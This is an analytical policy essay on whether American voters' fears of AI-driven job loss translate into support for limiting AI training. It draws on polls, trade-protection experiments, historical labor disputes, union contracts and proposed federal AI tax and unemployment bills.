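The Justice Research Group polled working-class voters for Working Families Power, a group allied with the Working Families Party. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 84 percent supported free training or education for workers displaced by AI, 79 percent supported rules forcing companies to share AI's productivity gains with their workers, and 69 percent supported a tax on large companies that replace workers, to pay for an unemployment fund. The sample was unusual. The New Republic reports that the pollsters contacted 2,511 registered voters, oversampled swing districts, and defined class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and financial security.

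Free training got 84 percent support in this poll and 37 percent in Verasight's. The samples and wording differ, and people also tend to endorse far more ideas when asked about each one separately than when checking boxes on a list. A politician who saw only the 84 percent figure would think people overwhelmingly demand retraining. Golin and Rauh's respondents did not become more willing to retrain when they got bad news, which suggests that many people favor retraining mainly for others.

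### Wanting AI to slow down

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents thought it was advancing too quickly. Only 1 percent of Americans thought it was advancing too slowly. Earlier in May, 71 percent of Americans chose "too fast" on a similar question. In January, Blue Rose asked about "the current pace" at which AI is advancing, and 57 percent chose "too fast", 26 percent "the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly".

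These are opinions about speed, and a person can hold one without wanting the government to act. Other polls come closer to a policy but remain vague. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the same poll, 76 percent felt that people need to keep up with AI's advance, which sounds more like a reason to learn about AI than to stop training it. Almost 75 percent wanted government action to prevent job losses from AI. If everyone answered both the question about slowing down and the one about job losses, at least about two in five wanted both, though perhaps for different reasons.

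In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Neither choice was to go slow, despite the article's title, *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A voter who favored the careful approach could want laboratories to test their models more carefully and still train the next one on schedule.

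People also wanted slower AI development before AI had caused any measurable job losses. Public Citizen cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing it down. Fear of future job losses could still explain this result, but the timing suggests that other worries were enough to produce a majority.

There is little evidence that worry about jobs itself leads people to support slower AI development. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support both, but those risks include much besides unemployment. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government, which weakens the hope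 that populist anger will produce a ban. The paper also cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. This is probably the most direct sign that fear for jobs can become support for limits on AI, although "regulation" could just as well mean a rule for employers.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical regulations for AI in workplaces, policing and war. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The gap was wider among those who expected AI to affect them personally, but a person's occupation did not predict support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that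 concern about jobs is widespread across groups. It could equally mean that support for regulation has little to do with jobs.

The polls show that people readily choose remedies that leave training lawful, and that most would like AI to go slower. But none of these pollsters asked people to choose between a training limit and the usual remedies for job loss, so we don't know which they would prefer if they could have only one. A pollster could ask people who fear for their jobs to rank income support, a guaranteed job, a ban on AI in their own occupation, and a rule that companies need a government license to train a more capable model, with the cost of each stated. If many ranked the training license first, that would cast doubt on premise 2.

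### How much voters care

In May 2026, Andy Hall argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that Americans were anxious about AI but that the backlash had not begun. Hall uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies, not just bad feeling. The best evidence is that people seldom bring AI up. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue in their own words, no more than 1 percent can have named AI. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in Blue Rose's ranking, although it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. Pollsters gave Hall the impression that it had not risen much further by May.

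People sound more preoccupied with losing jobs to AI when they are asked about it directly. In March, 56 percent told Blue Rose they were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job because of AI within a year. Only 52 percent were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. Since the second question also covers jobs lost to AI, the mention of AI must itself have raised some people's concern.

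By Hall's definition, the 17.7 percent who chose a ban on AI use in Verasight's survey may already be part of a backlash, but choosing a survey option is a weak form of demand. Hall also expects the parties to divide as proposals become more specific. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even at the expense of tech profits, or giving tech companies incentives to keep innovating. Helping workers was the more popular choice among both Harris voters, at 67 percent, and Trump voters, at 50 percent, so the two groups still favor the same priority despite the gap.

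An issue that ranks low with voters can still help a candidate. Blue Rose combined survey experiments on more than a thousand videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Under the plan in one sample script, anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protection from losing their home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The plan would be enormously expensive, and nothing in it would directly slow AI development. People who watch a video in a survey might skip it at home, but the results give candidates a reason to talk about AI before voters ask them to.

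Job losses could also change the votes of people who keep their jobs. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. This seems to conflict with Ladreit's experiment, in which greater anxiety about other people's jobs did not change policy preferences. Both could be right, because voters can punish the party in power for layoffs without wanting a particular remedy. Politicians would then be largely free to choose one.

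The Democratic victories of November 2026 are weak evidence about voters' views on AI. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives had backed the Working Families Party's proposals, according to Mother Jones, but people could easily have voted for them because of prices. In December 2025, 61 percent of Americans told Blue Rose that their lives had become less affordable over the past year. The election also came too early to test Hall's main prediction, because the rise in unemployment that Hall expects to set off a backlash had not happened.

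## Why job anger has restricted imports more than machines

When Americans lost their jobs to imports, the government helped them look for new ones and also taxed the imports. A tariff takes effect at the border, before the goods reach a shop or undercut a factory, so it fits poorly with premise 2, that people press for remedies where the harm occurs. If garment workers can get imports taxed at the port, claims handlers might also be able to get AI training limited.

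The parallel is looser than it appears, because the United States has authority over a laboratory in San Francisco but not over a factory in Cambodia. A tariff on Cambodian shirts makes them harder to sell in the United States without closing the factory, much as a tax on finished AI models would make the models harder to sell.

### Tariffs and adjustment assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for retraining and supports workers' incomes while they retrain. It also tops up the wages of some people aged 50 and older who take lower-paid jobs. It has served more than 5 million workers since 1974, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*. The business association NJBIA reports two rounds of grants to states for fiscal 2022, totaling about $222 million. In July 2022 the program's authorization lapsed, and the department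 had to stop approving new groups of workers. The program distributed about $90 million in fiscal 2023 and served 6,886 people. By April 2024 the department had received 669 petitions that it couldn't process, covering an estimated 103,518 workers.

Tariff revenue, by contrast, has risen. From fiscal 1980 to 2018, customs duties stayed between $28 billion and $53 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, according to USAFacts' *How much revenue does the federal government collect from tariffs?* Fortune (2025) reported $77 billion in fiscal 2024 and $195 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2025 total was more than two thousand times what the adjustment program distributed in 2023. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorize them. As a result, the government refunded $144.6 billion in fiscal 2026, while collecting $317.8 billion, according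 to Treasury data in *Charted* (Baranovsky, 2026). Tariffs under other laws remain, and importers have paid $22 billion to $25 billion a month since April, roughly three times the level before 2025.

These sums measure different things. A tariff high enough to stop all imports would raise no money, and the cost of retraining doesn't show much about how well it works. Anger over jobs also can't explain every tariff, since the government justified some of those the Supreme Court struck down as a response to fentanyl. Still, a president imposed them without a new vote in Congress, and the Court took about a year to rule against them. A president who wanted to stop a training run might stretch an old law in the same way, whether or not voters had asked for it.

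Job losses alone do not explain why imports have provoked more resistance than machines. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) cites an estimate that Chinese imports accounted for about 10 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost in the 2000s, or at most nearly 20 percent with indirect effects. Yet by April 2020 Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation," "robot" or "technology" in 29, according to *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021).

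### Why a tariff unites voters

Chaudoin and Mangini's model starts with a shock, such as freer trade or a new machine, that raises a country's total income but hurts some people. If the winners gain 100 and the losers lose 80, the country gains 20. The government can blunt the shock with a tariff or a limit on automation, which shrinks the gains and the losses together. It can also let the shock happen and transfer money from winners to losers. Some of the money leaks away in the process, and the leak gets worse as the transfer grows. The two groups end up with:

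winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

Here I is each group's income before the shock, and A is the country's total gain, which falls as the restriction p gets stricter. The winners pay t and the losers receive the smaller amount ℓ(t). α is greater than 1, and a larger α means a more unequal result.

In Chaudoin and Mangini's numerical example, both groups start with an income of 10. The shock raises the winners' income to 22.5 and lowers the losers' to 7.5. If a voter wants the losers to have 8.5, a restriction alone would cost the winners 5, while a transfer alone would cost them about 1.7. Transfers are cheaper until less than a fifth of each extra dollar reaches the losers. A voter who cared only about incomes would choose the same mix of restrictions and transfers whether imports or robots caused the shock.

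Chaudoin and Mangini then add economic nationalism to the model, meaning a wish for the country to export more and import less, apart from any effect on incomes. A tariff reduces imports, so a nationalist wants a higher tariff than the cheapest mix would include. Because the tariff saves some jobs, the nationalist also wants smaller transfers. But in a country that exports machines, a limit on automation hurts an export industry, so the same nationalist wants a weaker limit and larger transfers.

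A politician who promises a tariff can please both people who want to save jobs and people who want their country to depend less on foreigners. Those two goals conflict when the promise is to limit robots, sometimes for the same voter. The model also predicts that the conflict eases when the machines come from abroad, because limiting them no longer reduces the country's exports.

### Reading about a closed factory

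Chaudoin and Mangini tested the model on 3,154 Americans in September and October 2020. Everyone read an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the company moved the work overseas, moved it to another state, or replaced the workers with automation developed either by American firms or by European and Asian ones. Readers then rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting companies' ability to replace workers with automation. The researchers calculated each policy's share of each person's total support.

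After reading about American automation, people gave about 40 percent of their support to benefits, 32 percent to tariffs on foreign cars and 28 percent to limits on automation. So tariffs were slightly more popular than automation limits even when American technology had taken the jobs. When the technology was foreign, the share for automation limits rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share for benefits fell by 2.1.

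Those changes are in the direction the model predicts, but they are small. The share of respondents who favored tariffs was also not significantly larger when jobs moved overseas than when they moved to another state, which counts somewhat against the model. Chaudoin and Mangini argue that voters' ignorance can't explain the results, because the article stated the cause of the layoffs. But only 63 percent of respondents could identify that cause at the end of the survey. Confusion among the rest may have hidden larger effects, and it means the results could still have a simpler explanation, that people blame foreigners out of habit.

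Di Tella and Rodrik found much larger differences in 2018. They analyzed answers from 5,685 Americans, most of whom read that a garment plant with 900 workers was about to close. The reason varied, and a comparison group read about the plant's plans for the year with no mention of job losses. Respondents then chose one of three responses: do nothing, give financial help or training to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. These are the shares choosing import restrictions, adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and politics:

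| Reason for the closure | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure | 9% |
| Mistakes by management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses | 29% |

Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" added six points. The stories about foreign competition affected Trump supporters about three times as much as Clinton supporters, but Clinton supporters who read them became as protectionist as Trump supporters in the comparison group.

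The technology story made people more likely to choose to restrict imports, even though imports had nothing to do with the closure. Nobody could choose to restrict the technology, so people who wanted to stop something may have chosen import restrictions because they were the only restrictions offered. If so, people angry about AI might also accept whatever halt a politician offers, even one far removed from their own workplace.

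Blame also affected the kind of help people wanted. When managers had made mistakes, demand for financial help rose significantly, but demand for import restrictions hardly changed. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward bad managers with a tariff, which helps employers as well as workers. A restriction on AI would not reward such managers, so people who blame layoffs on greedy executives might support one. But they would be more likely to support a rule for those executives than a rule for the laboratory that sold them the software.

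Financial help was still the most popular answer throughout, chosen by 70 percent of the comparison group and roughly six in ten of those who read about Cambodia. The federal government nevertheless let its assistance program lapse and then raised tariffs to their highest levels in decades. Polls in which Americans favor retraining or an AI dividend are therefore weak evidence that they will get compensation.

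A Spanish experiment measured support for restricting machines as well as trade. In November and December 2018, 3,100 members of the workforce read one sentence about a company that was dismissing almost all its workers and moving production. Depending on the version, production was moving to another region of Spain, to Portugal or to China, and the new site would either hire workers or run entirely on robots. Respondents rated three government responses separately. Across all versions, about 79 percent favored retraining, 57 percent favored payments to the workers, and 51 percent wanted the government to prevent the change.

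When the company hired new workers elsewhere in Spain, 48 percent of respondents wanted the government to stop it. That rose to 55 percent when the new workers were Portuguese and 57 percent when they were Chinese. Using robots made no clear difference, even when the robots were in Portugal or China. No version changed support for payments or retraining. This fits the American finding that foreign workers provoke more resistance than machines do. But support for government intervention was substantial in every version, with about half the respondents willing to block the company. Every company in the experiment was also moving, so some respondents may have objected to the move rather than the robots.

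In a second experiment, the same respondents chose which of two unemployed people should have priority for a guaranteed income. They favored people who had lost jobs to technology about 20 percentage points more often than people dismissed for low productivity, but about as often as people who had lost jobs to offshoring or bad management. People evidently think workers displaced by machines deserve help, but no more than others who lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

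### Luddites and dockworkers

English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, stocking makers broke knitting frames, which had existed for two centuries. Many objected to particular uses of the frames, such as making shoddy stockings with cheap, untrained labor, and they often spared employers who paid the accepted rates. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth by hand, attacked frames that did this work mechanically. Before turning to violence, they had asked Parliament to enforce an old law against one of the machines in their trade. Parliament repealed that law in 1809 and made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

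The croppers knew who made the frames. Enoch and James Taylor, blacksmiths in the village of Marsden, built many of them and, according to tradition, also made the croppers' sledgehammers. A local saying went, "Enoch made them, Enoch shall break them." But the croppers mostly attacked the mills that used the frames. They came closest to attacking production when they ambushed wagons carrying new frames to a mill. This destroyed the machines before anyone could use them but left the workshop standing.

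An earlier crowd did target an inventor. In 1768, spinners in Lancashire broke into James Hargreaves's house and smashed his spinning jennies. Hargreaves was also their competitor, since he used the machines to spin yarn. He moved to Nottingham and continued his work there.

Dockworkers on the American West Coast accepted mechanization in exchange for money and job security. By 1960 shipping companies were starting to move cargo in containers, which needed far fewer people to load. The longshore union agreed to give up rules that limited the size of loads and required extra workers. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods, and guaranteed them a minimum weekly income if mechanization reduced their work. Employers also paid about $29 million over five and a half years, partly for early retirement. Cargo grew so much that they never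 had to pay out on the income guarantee.

The agreement bound the port employers but not the companies that built cranes and containers. Later port contracts have restricted machines more tightly, but they too bind employers. The 1960 deal also left out casual and partially registered workers. A similar deal over AI would probably protect the insurer's existing claims staff but not graduates hoping to join them.

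The Luddites tried to stop the machines and the dockworkers took payment for accepting them, but both dealt with the people who used the machines. This supports premise 2, although two cases can't establish a rule. The dockworkers also had good reason to deal with their employers, who could offer them money and secure jobs when a crane manufacturer could not.

### American laboratories as machine makers

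Most frontier laboratories are American, so Chaudoin and Mangini's reasoning implies that a limit on training would divide voters who unite behind a tariff. Someone who has lost a job to AI may still want the United States to lead in it. Compensating workers avoids that conflict. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would respond to fears about AI by making unemployment benefits broader and longer-lasting, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Chaudoin and Mangini's model predicts this kind of remedy in a country that exports the technology.

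Chinese models could change this. Chaudoin and Mangini expect an influx of foreign technology to make nationalists more willing to limit automation, including domestic automation. But if American insurers replaced their staff with a Chinese model, Congress could ban that model and leave American laboratories alone, or even subsidize them to replace it.

Countries without frontier laboratories would lose few exports by limiting AI, so the model predicts more support for restrictions among their voters. But their governments have few training runs to stop. They can restrict the use or sale of American models, which resembles a tariff and would affect the laboratories mainly by reducing their revenue.

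Tariffs also have wealthier supporters than a training limit would. A steel tariff benefits the owners of steel mills as well as their workers, and the owners can pay for lobbyists. A training limit would help claims handlers but hurt their employer, who wants a better model. Some companies would gain, such as those that sell work AI might replace, but most of them could protect themselves more easily with a rule for their own industry.

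Past machine makers are a poor guide to AI companies in one respect, because they were less well known. Few stocking makers can have blamed blacksmiths for their poverty, and few dockworkers could have named a crane manufacturer. A handful of AI companies and their wealthy founders are famous, and some of the companies' executives have publicly predicted mass unemployment. Anger at them may therefore lead to demands that the Taylor brothers never faced.

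AI companies also stay involved after the sale. Once the Taylors delivered a frame, the mill could run it without them. When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the company that trained the model often runs it in its own or a cloud provider's data center and charges for each use. Workers who want insurers to stop using the model therefore have a reason to confront the company that made it. But the company could meet their demand by refusing to serve insurers, without canceling a training run.

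Like the other surveys from before ChatGPT, these experiments provide little basis for predictions about AI, and they did not include a question about whether the government should stop a company from inventing a better machine. Chaudoin and Mangini also assume that the new technology makes the country richer overall, so any restriction would give up some of that gain. A voter who expects AI to end in catastrophe would reject that assumption and could consider a training limit worthwhile even if it saved no jobs and made the country lose its lead.

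## What laws and contracts on AI and jobs regulate

Premise 3, that remedies for job loss leave training lawful, is mostly a claim about how those remedies are worded. To test it, the table below lists measures that unions have won or politicians have proposed to protect workers, and the stage at which each acts, from data centers down to layoffs. None of them limits training. Some of the taxes could make a training run more expensive, and whether they do can depend on a single word.

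| Measure | What it requires | Stage | Status in December 2026 | Direct effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Ron Wyden's data center taxes | Operators pay a new tax and lose several tax breaks | Compute | Proposed | Raises the cost of compute for training and use alike |
| Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | AI companies pay a tax on tokens or revenue, which funds new jobs | Sale and use | Introduced in the House | None if only tokens sold count; slight if training tokens count |
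| Sen. Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Technology companies pay three taxes, which fund jobs programs and unemployment benefits | Sale and use | Introduced in the Senate | None, unless data generated during training counts |
| Hollywood writers' 2023 contract | Studios may not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it | Use | Term ended May 1, 2026 | None, but the union reserved a claim about training data |
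| Hollywood actors' 2023 contract | Studios need consent to make digital replicas, and must pay for them | Use | Term ended June 30, 2026 | None |
| East Coast port contract | Ports may not use fully automated equipment | Use | In force until September 30, 2030 | None |
| Safety operators in self-driving vehicles | A human must be on board | Use | Union demand; vetoed for heavy trucks in California | None |
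| State rules backed by the AFL-CIO | Humans oversee AI in health care decisions; employers face limits on surveillance | Use | Varies by state | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers report job losses due to AI | Layoffs and hiring | Introduced | None |
| Five other federal bills on data and retraining | Government studies the labor market and supports retraining | Layoffs and hiring | Introduced | None |
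| Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Government pays longer and broader unemployment benefits | After a layoff | Introduced in the Senate | None |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rules on use

Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, want to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the streets unless they carry a "safety operator". An owner who has to pay an operator saves little by buying a vehicle that drives itself. California's legislature passed such a rule for heavy trucks in 2023 and again in 2024, but the governor vetoed both bills. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that people get to decide how to "develop and implement" the technology.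 That sounds broader than the union's demand, which would still let a company train any driving software it liked. The company could even collect training data on public roads, since test vehicles often have a person behind the wheel already.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, is asking state legislatures to stop AI from surveilling workers and from making health care decisions without human oversight. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review claims, but only a licensed doctor or other health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctors' association sponsored the law mainly to protect patients, but the law also keeps some reviewers employed, however capable AI models become.

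Unions have asked Congress for much the same. The Economic Policy Institute's letter *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation* was signed by groups including the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. The signatories object to employers' surveillance, discrimination, privacy violations and threats to workers' livelihoods, but don't ask for a limit on training. They insist that any federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. That freedom would also cover state laws on training, so unions are helping to defend California's and New York's power to go beyond their current disclosure rules, whether or not they have training in mind.

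The port contract is stricter than anything the AFL-CIO is asking for. Dockworkers from Maine to Texas struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers must agree with the union on staffing before introducing other labor-saving technology, and an arbitrator can settle disputes. This is close to the worker consent to automation that Hall expects the public to demand. But the contract binds shipping lines and terminal operators, which don't train frontier models. It wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a system able to run a whole port and selling it in a port the contract doesn't cover, such as Rotterdam.

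Hollywood's unions had a more direct interest in training, because AI models are trained on their members' work. The agreement that ended the Writers Guild's 148-day strike in 2023 barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, so they couldn't use a machine-written draft to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. Studios also couldn't require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get its members' consent and pay them for digital replicas. Studios also had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain when they wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one. Both agreements expired in mid-2026, so the terms that replaced them may differ.

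The writers' agreement is the only one of these measures in which a union reserved the right to challenge AI training itself. The guild may argue that using writers' material to train AI violates the contract or other law, but the agreement doesn't settle whether it does, and it binds studios, not laboratories. Writers usually give the studio the copyright in their scripts, so in December 2024 the guild had to urge the studios to sue technology companies that had trained on members' work. The actors' 2023 agreement doesn't prohibit training on performances either.

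One bill in Congress, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena developers to find out which of their works were used to train a model, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill protects copyright rather than jobs, although many of the people it would help also fear for their jobs. Copyright disputes over training have so far led more readily to payments than to bans. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, after a judge found that training on books was lawful but keeping the pirated copies was not. A court could in principle order a developer to destroy a model, which would be far more serious for the developer than a payment.

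### Counting losses and helping workers

In June 2026 the research organization GovAI reviewed six federal bills on AI and work, all introduced between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* finds that the bills mainly aim to measure AI's effects on the workforce and to train workers. Training here means teaching people, so the AI Workforce Training Act, for example, does not concern the training of AI models.

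Two of the bills are mainly about measurement:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large employers and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor each quarter. They would say how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025.
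- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, also bipartisan, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, as well as official forecasts for occupations. It would also have the government study a rapid retraining program for displaced workers, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

The count of unfilled vacancies would be the most useful, since it could show losses that layoff notices miss, but it would also be the hardest to get right. An insurer that hires fewer graduates in a year of high interest rates and new software may not know which one caused the drop. GovAI raises this doubt about the bills generally, arguing that nobody has shown that employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that anyone can identify the workers likely to lose their jobs next. A later Senate bill would make reporting voluntary and forbid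 federal agencies to hold a refusal against a company, according to a list of AI bills from the American Action Forum. It would also set up a working group on data about entry-level workers.

The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit for teaching staff about machine learning, AI ethics and how to write prompts. The credit would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a bill with a similar credit, which would rise with inflation, and reports that the bill has been with the House Ways and Means Committee since February. Such a credit would, if anything, speed up the adoption of AI, and an AI laboratory that trains its staff might also claim it.

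The remaining three are the Workforce of the Future Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) is dated March 11, 2026, just inside GovAI's period. A commission could recommend almost anything, including a training limit.

Wyden's unemployment bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would expand unemployment benefits. Benefits now last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the bill would extend them to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Blake reports that people who retrain after losing a job to new technology could get up to 26 more weeks of what the bill calls transition wages, and that gig workers and others outside the regular system could get a "jobseeker's allowance". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, is a co-sponsor.

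The 8.5 percent trigger responds to the state of the economy, not to AI. Since the Second World War, American unemployment has reached that level only in the slumps of the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after 2008 and 2020. AI could do a lot of damage without setting off the trigger, particularly if the harm stays concentrated among young people looking for a first job. A graduate in that position could wait years for the 52 weeks and, without a work history, might not qualify for regular benefits, so the jobseeker's allowance may matter more.

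### Kelly's and Casar's taxes

Governments also have a fiscal reason to tax AI, apart from workers' anger. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali, *34 Ways to Tax AI*, 2026). If AI replaced a large part of the workforce, the Treasury would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

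Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and possible presidential candidate, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. The largest technology companies would pay three taxes, on digital advertising revenue, on AI use as measured by generated data, and on AI firms' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time. The fund would pay for service jobs that lead to careers, help small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. Roll Call reports no tax rates, and Kelly's office did not answer its question about how much the taxes would raise. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes an endorsement from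 Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, so the union that wants an operator in every robotaxi is also backing compensation.

The tax on AI use would be a poor measure of computing and a worse measure of jobs lost. According to the tax columnist Leahey (2026), the bill would tax "computational processing" but count it in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data, or about 1,700 words of plain English. A model might reason for several minutes and then reject an insurance claim in one word, which is a tiny fraction of a unit, while a two-megabyte vacation picture would count as 200 units.

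The tax on AI usage could also miss most of training. The first phase generates little data besides the weights. In reinforcement learning, though, the model writes out huge numbers of attempts at each task. Those attempts would count if the tax applies to all data that a model generates, but not if "AI usage" means only use by customers. A company that spends heavily on training has lower profits, at least in the short run, so it would probably owe less under the excess-profits tax.

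Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, 2026. It is an excise tax, meaning a tax on a particular product or activity. The company would owe whichever of these is larger, at the starting rates:

tax for the year = 2% × value of tokens, or 3% × AI revenue

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise as unemployment goes above that. The unemployment measure is U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work, according to the bill summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, even if nobody had lost a job to AI. Revenue includes certain deals with affiliated companies, so a laboratory couldn't avoid the tax by selling to its parent company at a low price.

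Companies are liable for the tax if they develop, sell access to or modify certain foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) likewise says that a company can be covered because it develops such a model. But a company that is liable for a tax does not necessarily owe it on everything it does, just as a brewery pays tax on its beer but usually not on its experiments.

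For models with freely downloadable weights, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An American insurer that replaced staff with a free Chinese model would owe the tax. This rule is the only part of the tax that depends on whether a particular employer cut labor costs, so it would face the attribution problem that GovAI describes.

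It is less clear whether the tax applies to training, because descriptions of what it taxes differ. Rep. Greg Casar describes a tax on the value of the tokens that companies "sell", which would exclude tokens used in training or by a laboratory's own researchers, because nobody buys them. PRIA describes the value of tokens "processed", which could include both, although it adds that some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. The official title of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) refers to "token usage", which could mean either. Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor, calls it a tax on "certain uses of AI", which suggests the narrower reading. According to Puresource News, an earlier outline by Casar would have counted the computing power used to train models as well as to run them, to stop companies from manipulating their token counts. The bill instead addresses manipulation by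 using two bases, tokens and revenue.

### The tax on a sale and on a training run

Suppose an insurer uses AI to replace staff who cost $10 million a year. *Payrolls to Prompts* puts the price of AI at about three cents for each dollar of labor, so the insurer pays an AI company about $300,000. If the tokens are worth what the insurer paid for them, 2 percent of their value is $6,000 and 3 percent of the revenue is $9,000. The AI company owes the larger amount, $9,000. Even if it passes all of that on, the insurer pays 3.09 cents for each dollar of labor it replaces.

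That is unlikely to save many jobs. Casar wants the tax to help offset the tax break companies get when they automate, since they pay payroll taxes on people but not on software. The employer's share of those taxes is 7.65 percent of most wages, or up to $765,000 on the staff in this example. To match it, Congress would have to tax the AI at about 255 percent. The bill would help workers mainly by creating a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs done mainly by people in construction, child care and other fields. Each $1 billion of AI revenue would bring in $30 million, enough for about 400 jobs at $75,000 each.

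The token base would matter when a company sells cheaply or gives its product away. If the tokens in the insurer's contract were worth $600,000, the company would owe $12,000 on them instead of the tax on its revenue. The token base would apply whenever the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would take a hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips a month. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Under the narrow reading of Casar's bill, the tax on this run would be zero. The broad reading would require someone to put a value on tokens that were never for sale. If the model read 20 trillion tokens valued at $1 per million, they would be worth $20 million and the tax would be $400,000, or about 0.3 percent of the cost of renting the chips.

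Even that may be too high, because the company pays only the larger of the two amounts. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million on its revenue. Adding $20 million of training tokens wouldn't change the bill unless all its tokens together were worth more than $15 billion. On either reading, training would probably add nothing to the bill of a company that sells most of what its models produce. But a laboratory that kept its best models to itself and used them heavily for research could owe a lot on the broad reading, unless the research exemption covered it.

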